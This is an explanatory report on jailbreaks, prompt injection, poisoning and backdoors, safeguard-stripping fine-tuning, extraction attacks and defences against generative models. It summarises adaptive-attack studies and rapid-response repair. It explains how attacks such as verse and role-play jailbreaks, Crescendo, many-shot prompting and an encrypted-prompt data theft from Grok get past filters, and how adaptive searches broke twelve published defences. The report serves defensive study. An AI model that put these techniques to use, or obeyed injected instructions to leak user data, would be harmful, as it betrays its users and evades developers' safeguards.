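# Defending generative models against new attacks: fast adaptation or investment in different defences

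## Attacks on generative models and the defences they meet

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, produce text, and many now also work as agents that open web pages, run programs and send messages for a user. Developers try to stop their models from doing things like explaining how to build a weapon or break into a computer network. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have kept finding ways around these safeguards, and blocking one has often left others that still work.

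The two kinds of attack that come up most often are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that make it act against the user's wishes. Other attackers tamper with the data a model learns from, retrain a finished model to remove its safeguards, or extract the model or the data inside it. The US standards agency NIST covers roughly the same ground in its taxonomy, which sorts attacks on generative systems into evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and misuse.

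### How a model comes to refuse, and what it reads

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, and it partly absorbs whatever that text contains about poisons or malware. A New York Times article in The Indian Express describes the next stage, in which developers show the system thousands of requests that it should not answer and use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to push it towards refusing them. The model generalises from these examples instead of following a complete list of banned requests, so it refuses many requests that were not in its training but fails to refuse others that it should.

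Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, trace failures of refusal training to two weaknesses, a distinction they take from earlier research. The first is a conflict of objectives. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests but also reward it for being helpful and following instructions, and an attacker can word a request so that the model complies instead of refusing. The second is a mismatch in generalisation. The model can understand a request in a rare language or an odd spelling, but its refusal training included few requests in that form.

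A language model also has no separate channel for instructions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of four leading models by the safety organisation FAR.AI, lists the regions of a model's input that an attacker can manipulate: the developer's or operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation, the user's current request, and the descriptions and results of any tools. All of this reaches the model as one sequence of text fragments. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but that weighting is a learned tendency. The model's architecture does not prevent a sentence on a web page from working as an instruction. The security company Adversa AI compares this with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program fails to tell its own query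 from text that a visitor typed into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the data separately, but language models have no equally firm separation.

### What attackers can reach

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- With white-box access the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how a small change in the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, has this.
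- With black-box access to scores, the attacker sends inputs and sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs.
- With black-box access to generated text, the attacker sees only the finished answer, as an ordinary ChatGPT user does.

At all three levels, Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of rented processors can beat it in a day. Some attackers need no access to the model, because they control a page in its input or a document in its training data.

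The people who attack generative models range from hobbyists and paid testers to criminals and governments. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. According to The Indian Express, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies.

### Jailbreaks

Most jailbreaks need only an ordinary user's access. The simplest is role-play, in which the user gives the model a character or profession for which the forbidden answer would be appropriate, so that being helpful conflicts with refusing. False claims about a user's own profession can be hard to defend against, because some people who make the same claims are telling the truth. The security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences.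 As an article in The Indian Express points out, closing that loophole could also stop people who really are protecting a network. Every safeguard in this field risks some false refusals, in which it blocks harmless requests.

Disguised wording exploits the mismatch in generalisation between a model's capabilities and its refusal training. The user translates, misspells or encodes the request, or puts it into a picture. The model still recovers the meaning, but its refusal training does not carry over to the disguised form, or a filter outside the model fails to detect it.

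Gradual steering spreads the request over a conversation. In *Explained*, Kumari describes how Crescendo, a technique Microsoft researchers published in 2024, starts with harmless questions and could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. A filter that checks each message separately may block none of them, and the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues.

A related method fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant has already complied with harmful requests. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input. Much of their usefulness depends on this ability, but it can also lead them to comply with a new harmful request.

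In automated search, software proposes an input, scores the model's response and revises the input. One well-known method, GCG, uses white-box access to find a string of characters that looks like nonsense to a person but makes the model less likely to refuse. Nasr and colleagues report that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a suffix of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They find such methods unreliable on language models and generally recommend searches that work on readable text, in which a second language model suggests changes and keeps the ones that score well. These searches can run with black-box access. A search that uses feedback to defeat a particular defence is an adaptive attack, and much of the argument over how to test defences is about such attacks.

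### The verse study

Bisconti and colleagues, most of them at the Italian company DEXAI and Sapienza University in Rome, tested whether phrasing a forbidden request as a poem is enough to get a model to comply. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each of which expressed such a request through imagery and ended with one explicit instruction. Eight poems concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six concerned cyberattacks, three concerned the manipulation of people, and three concerned the loss of human control over AI systems. They sent each poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine developers. Three other language models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample.

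The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, averaged 62% but varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 poems, Claude Opus 4.1 answered 35%, GPT-5 answered 10%, and GPT-5 nano, a small model, refused every one. Small models often resisted the attack better than larger ones from the same developer. The group suggests this may be because the small models could not work out what the metaphors meant.

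The twenty poems were hand-picked, which could explain their success. So the group also had a model turn 1,200 harmful requests from MLCommons AILuminate, a standard safety benchmark, into verse using one fixed method. The requests succeeded 8% of the time as prose and 43% as verse. The rate rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models and from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's, though Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted verse slightly better than prose.

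These figures measure how often models failed to refuse more than how dangerous their answers were. The judges marked an answer unsafe if it contained harmful instructions or merely went along with the request. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a likely lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with that rule and with their own remark that model judges tend to overcount harmful answers. They also tested the models at default settings, without the additional filters a company might add, and did not establish which feature of verse causes the effect. The effect itself looks solid, since the same models received the same requests in both prose and verse.

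The New York Times article gives the number of systems as 31, but the verse study covered 25. The larger figure probably comes from a later test by an overlapping team. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models on requests from the same safety test, rewritten in five styles other than verse. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones 55%. Mock-theological debate worked best, at 65%, and a stream-of-consciousness memoir worst, at 37%. Verse therefore seems to be one of many unfamiliar forms that weaken refusal, and a developer who trained a model on poems alone would still have to defend it against other forms, such as theological debate.

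The strongest models of mid-2026 resist disguises of this kind much better. *AI Security Leaderboard* breaks known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as framings, encodings and fixed follow-up messages, which combine into more than 100 million variants. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it removed a model's safeguards on more than 75% of requests in a domain. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The experts' combinations yielded 385 against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither approach found any against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

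That clean result is limited because the test excluded every method that adjusts to the target's responses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, included such methods and tested three recent Claude models on 7,826 harmful aims. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used iterative search, and a newer version was not always more resistant than the previous one. AI Frontiers also reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

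### Prompt injection and the Grok report

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without access to the model, by placing text where an agent will find it. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream. It harms the user through stolen data, deleted files or unauthorised emails. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey by an international panel of experts, training against malicious inputs improved during 2025 and the success rates of prompt injections fell. Many models now ignore a bare command on a web page.

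Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), published on 20 August, describes a way past that improvement. The attacker's web page contains encrypted instructions and what is needed to decrypt them. To a filter that scans text without running code, the instructions are meaningless characters. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts the instructions in the protected environment where it runs programs. They come back as the output of its own tool, and no filter checks them again. In the demonstration, Grok then sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them. The user saw no warning and did not click on anything.

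*Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Xakep, reports that about 40% of 20 attempts with encrypted prompts succeeded. That is about eight successes, too few for a precise rate. The failures are more informative, because most came from Grok's decryption errors and few, if any, from a safeguard that detected the attack.

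Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June and wrote again on 4 and 10 August. xAI acknowledged the first report but gave no date for a repair, and the attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after that report. Specialists use the term "exposure time" for the period from an attack's first use until the flaw is repaired. xAI had been slow to repair flaws before. Willison (2024) noted that the company had closed an earlier set of prompt-injection reports about Grok as merely "Informational". Punto Informatico's *Grok svela dati personali con la generazione dei riassunti* reports that Microsoft, by contrast, released a patch for a flaw that leaked data from its Copilot assistant.

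In a similar attack on Google's Gemini, the researchers could not steal data by the same route because Gemini's code environment cannot contact outside websites, according to РБК-Украина's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026). This restriction had no bearing on harmful answers, and the researchers did get Gemini to write instructions for an incendiary weapon. By August the attack succeeded far less often against Gemini, but Adversa AI could not tell whether new filters or a new model version explained the change.

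Adversa AI sells a product that it says stops this attack on coding agents, and the success rates come from its own tests. It did not claim to have seen criminals use the technique. Its advice to fix the controls around the model rather than the model itself suits its business, though the Gemini result offers some independent support for it.

### Attacks on the training data and on the model itself

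Poisoning attacks corrupt a model's training data. Developers collect more text and pictures from the open web than anyone can check, so an attacker who can publish something there, or who supplies a dataset, may get it into the training set. Crude poisoning introduces errors or bias. Subtler poisoning plants a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. The attacker's examples pair a rare phrase with some unwanted behaviour, and the trained model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. A safety test will miss the backdoor unless it happens to include the phrase.

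Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, and companies often use it to adapt models to their own needs. It can also remove safeguards, because models learn to refuse through training, and more training on examples of compliance can undo this. The attacker needs either an open-weight model or an account with a developer that lets customers fine-tune its models. The article in The Indian Express describes Heretic, a tool that removes the refusals of an open model with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told the newspaper that this was very complicated a year earlier and that now "you can just do it from your phone". The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or update modified copies, which limits every defence that depends on repairing a model after release.

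Extraction attacks are used to obtain training data, hidden instructions or the model itself. Models memorise parts of their training data, and a persistent user with black-box access can sometimes get them to reproduce private or copyrighted passages. Other attacks target the developer's hidden instructions, and a variant of Adversa AI's attack extracted Gemini's. A competitor can collect a model's answers in bulk to train an imitation, or break into the developer's computers and steal the parameters. When answers are collected in bulk, each request may look innocent, so the defender has to judge accounts and volumes of traffic instead.

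### Image generators

An image generator turns a prompt into a numerical representation of its meaning and produces a picture to match. Its developer can filter prompts, check finished pictures, or alter the model so that it no longer produces a given person, style or kind of scene. Researchers call this last defence erasing a concept.

Each of these defences has a corresponding attack. A user with ordinary access can search for wording that a prompt filter allows but that the generator still represents as something close to the forbidden subject. Even a string of non-words may work. Some erasure methods mostly cut the link between a word and the pictures that go with it, leaving the ability to draw those pictures in the parameters. An attacker can then bring the "erased" concept back by finding another input that produces it, or by fine-tuning an open-weight generator on a few examples.

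### Where a defence can act

Developers combine safeguards at several stages, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence in depth. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". That is less true when the layers share a weakness. For example, a text filter and a model's refusal training may both miss the same unfamiliar wording.

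| Place | What the defender does | Attacks it mainly meets | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes dangerous material before training; checks where data came from | Requests for dangerous knowledge; poisoning | Harmful and useful knowledge overlap; changes usually have to wait for a new model |
| Training | Rewards refusal; trains on known attacks; teaches the model to rank instructions by their source | Jailbreaks; prompt injection | Unfamiliar forms, such as the verse of Bisconti and colleagues; fine-tuning can undo it |
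| Input and output filters | Runs a safety classifier, a separate model or a detector inside the main one, that blocks dangerous inputs or answers | Jailbreaks; some prompt injections; forbidden images | Text the filter cannot read, as in Adversa AI's attack; false refusals |
| System design | Limits the tools, data and web addresses within the model's reach; asks the user before risky steps | Prompt injection | A less capable agent; no protection against a harmful answer in the chat |
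| Monitoring and accounts | Watches use, bans accounts, updates defences after new attacks | Repeated or large-scale misuse; extraction | Often acts after the first success; cannot reach copies of open-weight models |

Few people in the field would rely only on the defences in any single row of this table, but they disagree about where additional effort should go. Some researchers favour rapid response, in which developers accept that new attacks will get through, watch for them, and update the defences from the few examples observed. Others want developers to find the attacks first by automated red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to learn its weaknesses. A third group favours layered filters that make each attack slow and expensive. Advocates of structural defences assume that somebody will always manage to deceive the model, so they design the system around it to limit what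 a deceived model can do. The last group would change what the model itself knows and how developers train it. The choice depends on whether defending against known attacks also protects against new ones, whether defenders can find and fix an attack before it does serious harm, and whether anyone can build a model that stays robust.

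## How defences are tested, and what stronger tests found

Researchers usually summarise a defence by its attack success rate and its false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero, because a filter can stop every attack by blocking every request, or avoid all false refusals by blocking nothing.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks that would succeed if nothing stopped them. Four filters might perform like this:

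| Filter | Attack success rate | Attacks that get through | False refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | 100% | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Filter A | 10% | 10 | 1% | 99 |
| Filter B | 2% | 2 | 20% | 1,980 |
| Blocks everything | 0% | 0 | 100% | 9,900 |

Attacks succeed one-fifth as often against filter B as against filter A, but filter B stops only eight more attacks and blocks 1,881 more harmless requests. That trade-off may be acceptable if a single successful attack could help somebody build a weapon, but it would ruin a homework assistant. Even filter A blocks more harmless requests (99) than attacks (90), because attacks are rare.

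Real detectors show the same trade-off. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of web pages that were identical except that one contained a prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, wrongly flagged 1.4% of them in HTML form, but its overall accuracy implies that it caught only about one attack in nine.

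Testing agents is more complicated because an agent can resist an attack by abandoning the user's task. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the attack success rate and how often the agent finishes the user's task with and without an attack.

### What the benchmarks count

HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*, is a common benchmark for jailbreaks. It lists 510 harmful behaviours, in categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. A method of attack produces inputs meant to bring about one of these behaviours, and the model under test answers them. For a behaviour y and N inputs x₁ to x_N, the attack success rate is

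ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to input xᵢ, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Mazeika and colleagues used this procedure to compare 18 methods of attack on 33 models and defences. No attack worked on everything, and no defence stopped everything.

HarmBench set a standard procedure because small differences in testing had made earlier results incomparable. Changing the maximum length of the model's answer could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens. Many earlier classifiers also failed on simple unusual cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies.

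AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests agents against prompt injection. An agent works with simulated tools in one of four settings: an office, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Each case pairs a task from the user with a conflicting task that the attacker has hidden in material the agent retrieves. Programs check whether the agent completed each task, for example whether it sent the attacker's email. This avoids judging whether text is harmful, and it shows how much useful work the agent still does. AgentDojo includes ready-made attack templates.

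Testers still have to decide whether to count an attack as successful when the agent attempts the attacker's action but gets a detail wrong, such as an account number. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports AgentDojo results both ways. Counting these failed attempts as successes raised the attack success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points when the agent read the material as text, and by up to 6.2 when it read the material as an image.

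Whether a test counts attempts or tasks matters much more. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attack success rate of 8% per attempt and one of 90% per task, with hundreds of attempts allowed, could therefore describe equally strong defences.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a defence against a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. It takes few resources, anyone can repeat it, and every defence faces the same attacks. However, the designers of a defence may know those attacks or have trained on them. A low attack success rate may then mean only that the defence recognises familiar wording.

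Even without such overfitting, the scores are hard to interpret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares how often models answer unsafely to plain requests and to the same requests transformed by a jailbreak technique. The average gap was 7.57 percentage points, down from 19.8 in version 0.5. The drop could reflect progress, but the average gap for three of the systems was still about 21 points. A gap can also be small because the model failed to decode a disguised request or the evaluator failed to understand a disguised answer.

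Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop of four steps: propose inputs, score the results, select the most promising, and update the method before trying again. Both a person working by hand and a program sending thousands of queries can follow these steps.

Security researchers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a defence works, a principle the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Machine-learning researchers had seen why this matters when many defences for image classifiers failed once attackers adapted. Even so, most tests of defences for language models used old attack strings, or general-purpose attack software that nobody had adjusted to the defence. An early warning came in April 2025, when Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against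 Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

The best-known test of this kind appeared in October 2025. Its fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and Nasr and colleagues later presented it at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference. They attacked 12 published defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add instructions to the model's input. Spotlighting marks off trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO uses an optimised protective prompt.
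- Training defences teach the model from examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to break off harmful answers, is aimed at jailbreaks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are aimed at prompt injection.
- The four filters were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action again.

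The researchers had four attack methods and used the ones they thought most likely to work against each defence. They tried GCG, the white-box search for nonsense strings, only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning method, an attacking model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and training strengthened whatever had worked. In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and a critic model scored the results from 1 to 10. The program kept a varied pool of the best attempts and made up to 800 queries per case. The fourth method was a public contest for human attackers.

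The table compares the results with those of fixed or weaker attacks. For Prompt Sandwiching, the filters and MELON, both figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A dash means that Nasr and colleagues discuss only the new figure.

| Kind | Defence | Success of fixed or earlier attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
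| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | – | 96% (GCG), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | almost no missed attacks | over 80% |
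| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

Many of the successful attacks exploited the way the defence worked. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the search found prompts that presented the attacker's task as a necessary step towards it. The filters look for text that resembles an attack, so the search found wording that resembled an ordinary office note. A stricter filter would catch more of these notes but also block more real ones. Against MELON on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence. With a description of MELON, it succeeded in 95%, because it found instructions that stayed inactive during MELON's second run.

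Automated attacks can also earn high scores that show nothing about the defence. In tests of StruQ, the attacking model earned such a score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target echo it. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

The headline figures do not show how much results differ between the underlying models. Spotlighting's 1% matches its result on the model that MetaSecAlign had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded in 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defence did little against even the old attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the same attack succeeded in 0% of cases with or without a defence, so the static test could not show whether any of the defences helped.

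The search did show differences between the defences. On GPT-5 Mini it succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 81% with Protect AI, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences make a model no more robust than it was without them. That fits their results on other models better than those on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting seems to have helped without reducing the number of tasks completed. They believe, but did not test, that a larger search budget would also break GPT-5 Mini. This is plausible, since each search ran only once and results vary a lot between runs.

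Some defences made the agent much worse at ordinary work. The agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the filters, but an agent that fails at most of its work would be hard to sell.

### The human attackers

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Each competitor wrote a text, which the organisers' system placed in something the agent would read. The competitor then watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. Successful texts earned more points if they were shorter. The organisers hid the names of the models and did not tell competitors whether a defence was in place.

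According to Nasr and colleagues, the competitors beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Often only a few per cent of submissions worked, so a defender who looked only at the success rate per attempt would have felt safe. For some combinations of model and defence, the rate appears as 0.0%, presumably because of rounding.

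In several challenges, the defended agent did worse than the undefended one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% without it. This difference probably reflects the contestants' behaviour more than the effect of Spotlighting, because different people chose different challenges, and anyone who had found a working text had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it.

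The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them. This compares one run of a program with what may have been hundreds of people, and a scenario counted as a human success if any one of them succeeded. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

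### What the study does not settle

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the tests of filters, the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which users would not normally see. The study therefore shows whether a defence can be broken but not how much time and money that would take, which is the main question for a developer who hopes to make attacks slow and expensive.

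The figures also cannot be used to rank the defences. The team kept close to each defence's original test, so the benchmarks, models and attack methods differ from row to row. The AgentDojo results for the search come from 80 cases in three of the four settings, because the team left out banking as less realistic. Even a better result could not have proved a defence secure, since in the team's view a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

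All twelve defences stayed the same while the attacker experimented, so the study did not measure how well a defender would do by noticing the early attempts and updating the defence. The paper's title describes the order of moves in the tests, but in a running service the defender can move again.

The team also left out structural defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Injections would have been certain to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios, because they arrive after the plan is fixed. Nasr and colleagues add that such designs suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. The standard attack succeeded in 4.2% of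 cases and an adaptive one in 2.6%. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard one. It used a single hand-written template, and the paper calls the contrast with other defences suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Measurements from 2026

He and colleagues repeated the comparison for seven defences on two small open-weight models, using the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

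Most of the rise on Qwen3-4B came from the defences that had looked best on the static test. PIGuard went from about 6% to 50%, MELON from 6% to 30% and MetaSecAlign from 5% to 25%. Spotlighting, which had already looked poor on the static test, went only from 46% to 53%, so PIGuard ended up nearly as weak despite its much better static score.

The size of the average gap is less certain. The static figures come from 420 cases, but the adaptive ones come from 40 that He and colleagues selected because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. Even with no defence, the success rate rose from 46% to 58%, so part of the gap must come from easier targets or generally stronger attacks. Because He and colleagues were also introducing their own defence, they had some reason to show the others at their weakest. Adaptive results also depend heavily on who is attacking and for how long. MetaSecAlign's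 25% is far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached on a larger model, with 800 queries per case instead of 200.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, isolated the effect of an attacker's persistence. They set language models against each other in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model protects a password. In another, it decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker can forge reviewers' scores. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all earlier rounds, while the defender started each round with no memory of them.

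| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures for the full 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Success was still rising when the rounds ended.

More attempts alone would raise the attackers' win rate somewhat, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 battles, while those with the same 15 attempts but no such record won none. This is fairly direct evidence that the attackers won by learning from the defender. Memory also helped the defender. In a separate test, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against a defender with no memory and 17 of 54 against one that remembered the conversation.

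They also recorded successful attacks and replayed them. The replayed attacks succeeded in 67% of trials on the model they had originally worked on, but in only 12% on the other models. A fixed set of attacks collected on one model may therefore be a very weak test of another. The benchmark is also limited, because most combinations of models and scenario had only five battles, the agents had no real tools, and an attacking model may refuse to write some attacks that a person would try.

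The same pattern appears with attacks from real websites. Chen and colleagues took injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live pages and replayed them unchanged. These injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When software used the agent's responses to revise each injection, with up to 64 attempts, success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

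Jailbreak success rates are much lower for the newest Claude models, though these rates are per attempt. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.17% of attempts and an adaptive tree search in 5% to 9%. On Fable 5.1, however, a single persuasive message with no follow-up worked 7.63% of the time, nearly as often as the full search. Some of the gap between static and adaptive results may therefore come from testing stale static attacks, rather than from their lack of feedback.

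By late 2026, even attacks written by people had become less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a large public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These were transfer attacks, written for other models, so this was close to a static test. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker in which many AI agents search together and share notes. It succeeded against models that had seemed robust, and all of the models became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. The team had switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, and the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. The test therefore measures whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, which is a broader question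 than whether an attacker could do damage.

Other researchers will find it hard to check results like these. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most teams do not release their adaptive attackers, because criminals could use them. The only openly available attacker they could reproduce had very little success, even on an older generation of models. An outside tester must therefore build a new attacker or use the old fixed attacks, which current models mostly resist.

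## The case for repairing defences quickly after each new attack

Nasr and colleagues tested fixed defences, but the developer of a hosted model can see how people use it and change its safeguards when an attack succeeds. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a strategy based on this advantage. The paper came from researchers at Anthropic, New York University and the research programme MATS, and was published almost a year before Nasr and colleagues' study.

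The argument for quick repair starts from the record of failed defences. A decade of work and thousands of papers on protecting image classifiers had produced only what Nicholas Carlini called "limited progress". Defences for language models seemed to be doing no better. People publicly broke Circuit Breakers, one of the strongest defences of the time, within hours of its release.

Peng and colleagues therefore propose that developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed, monitor for them, and block the whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of waiting for a defence that nobody can break. They acknowledge that this works best where a single harmful answer does little damage.

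The hard part is blocking a whole class of attacks after seeing only a few examples. A filter can easily block the exact text of one jailbreak, but the attacker then only has to reword it.

### From one example to a repaired classifier

Repair begins when the developer observes a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a check too slow to block a harmful answer can still recognise it after the user has received it. This is reasonable for many services, because they send words to the user as the model produces them, and waiting for a careful review by a person or a large model would delay every conversation. In the experiments, a classifier built on Llama 3 70B performed this check.

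The next step is jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model writes many variants of the observed jailbreak as training data. The group gave Llama 3.1 70B one example and a different harmful aim. The model summarised the example's strategy, then wrote a new attack in the same style. It made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread across many harmful aims, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the technique and not just one topic.

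Many of these attempts failed. In one, the model was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked for a household device that could warn a community of an emergency. The training sets contained about 1,000 attacks per strategy, so failures like this apparently stayed in and were labelled as attacks.

The developer then retrains the input classifier, which reads each prompt before the main model answers it. Peng and colleagues trained Llama Guard 2, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real queries to ChatGPT. The training needed only one pass through the data and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so retraining takes little compute.

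Finally, the developer recalibrates the threshold that determines which classifier scores lead to a block. Retraining shifts the scores, so a retrained classifier might catch more attacks only because it blocks more of everything. To rule this out, the group reset the threshold so that the system refused as often as before. But they did this on the training data, and a classifier can behave differently on prompts it has not seen.

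### RapidResponseBench

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure how well such repairs work. It contains six jailbreak strategies, each with a variant that the defender does not see before the test.

| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until the target complies | Adds translation, misspellings and stray characters |
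| ReNeLLM | Places the request inside another task, such as completing a table or some code | Uses a different task, completing a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Adds another instruction that conflicts with refusing |
| Many-shot | Fills the context with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Steers a conversation gradually | Encodes the user's messages |
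| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

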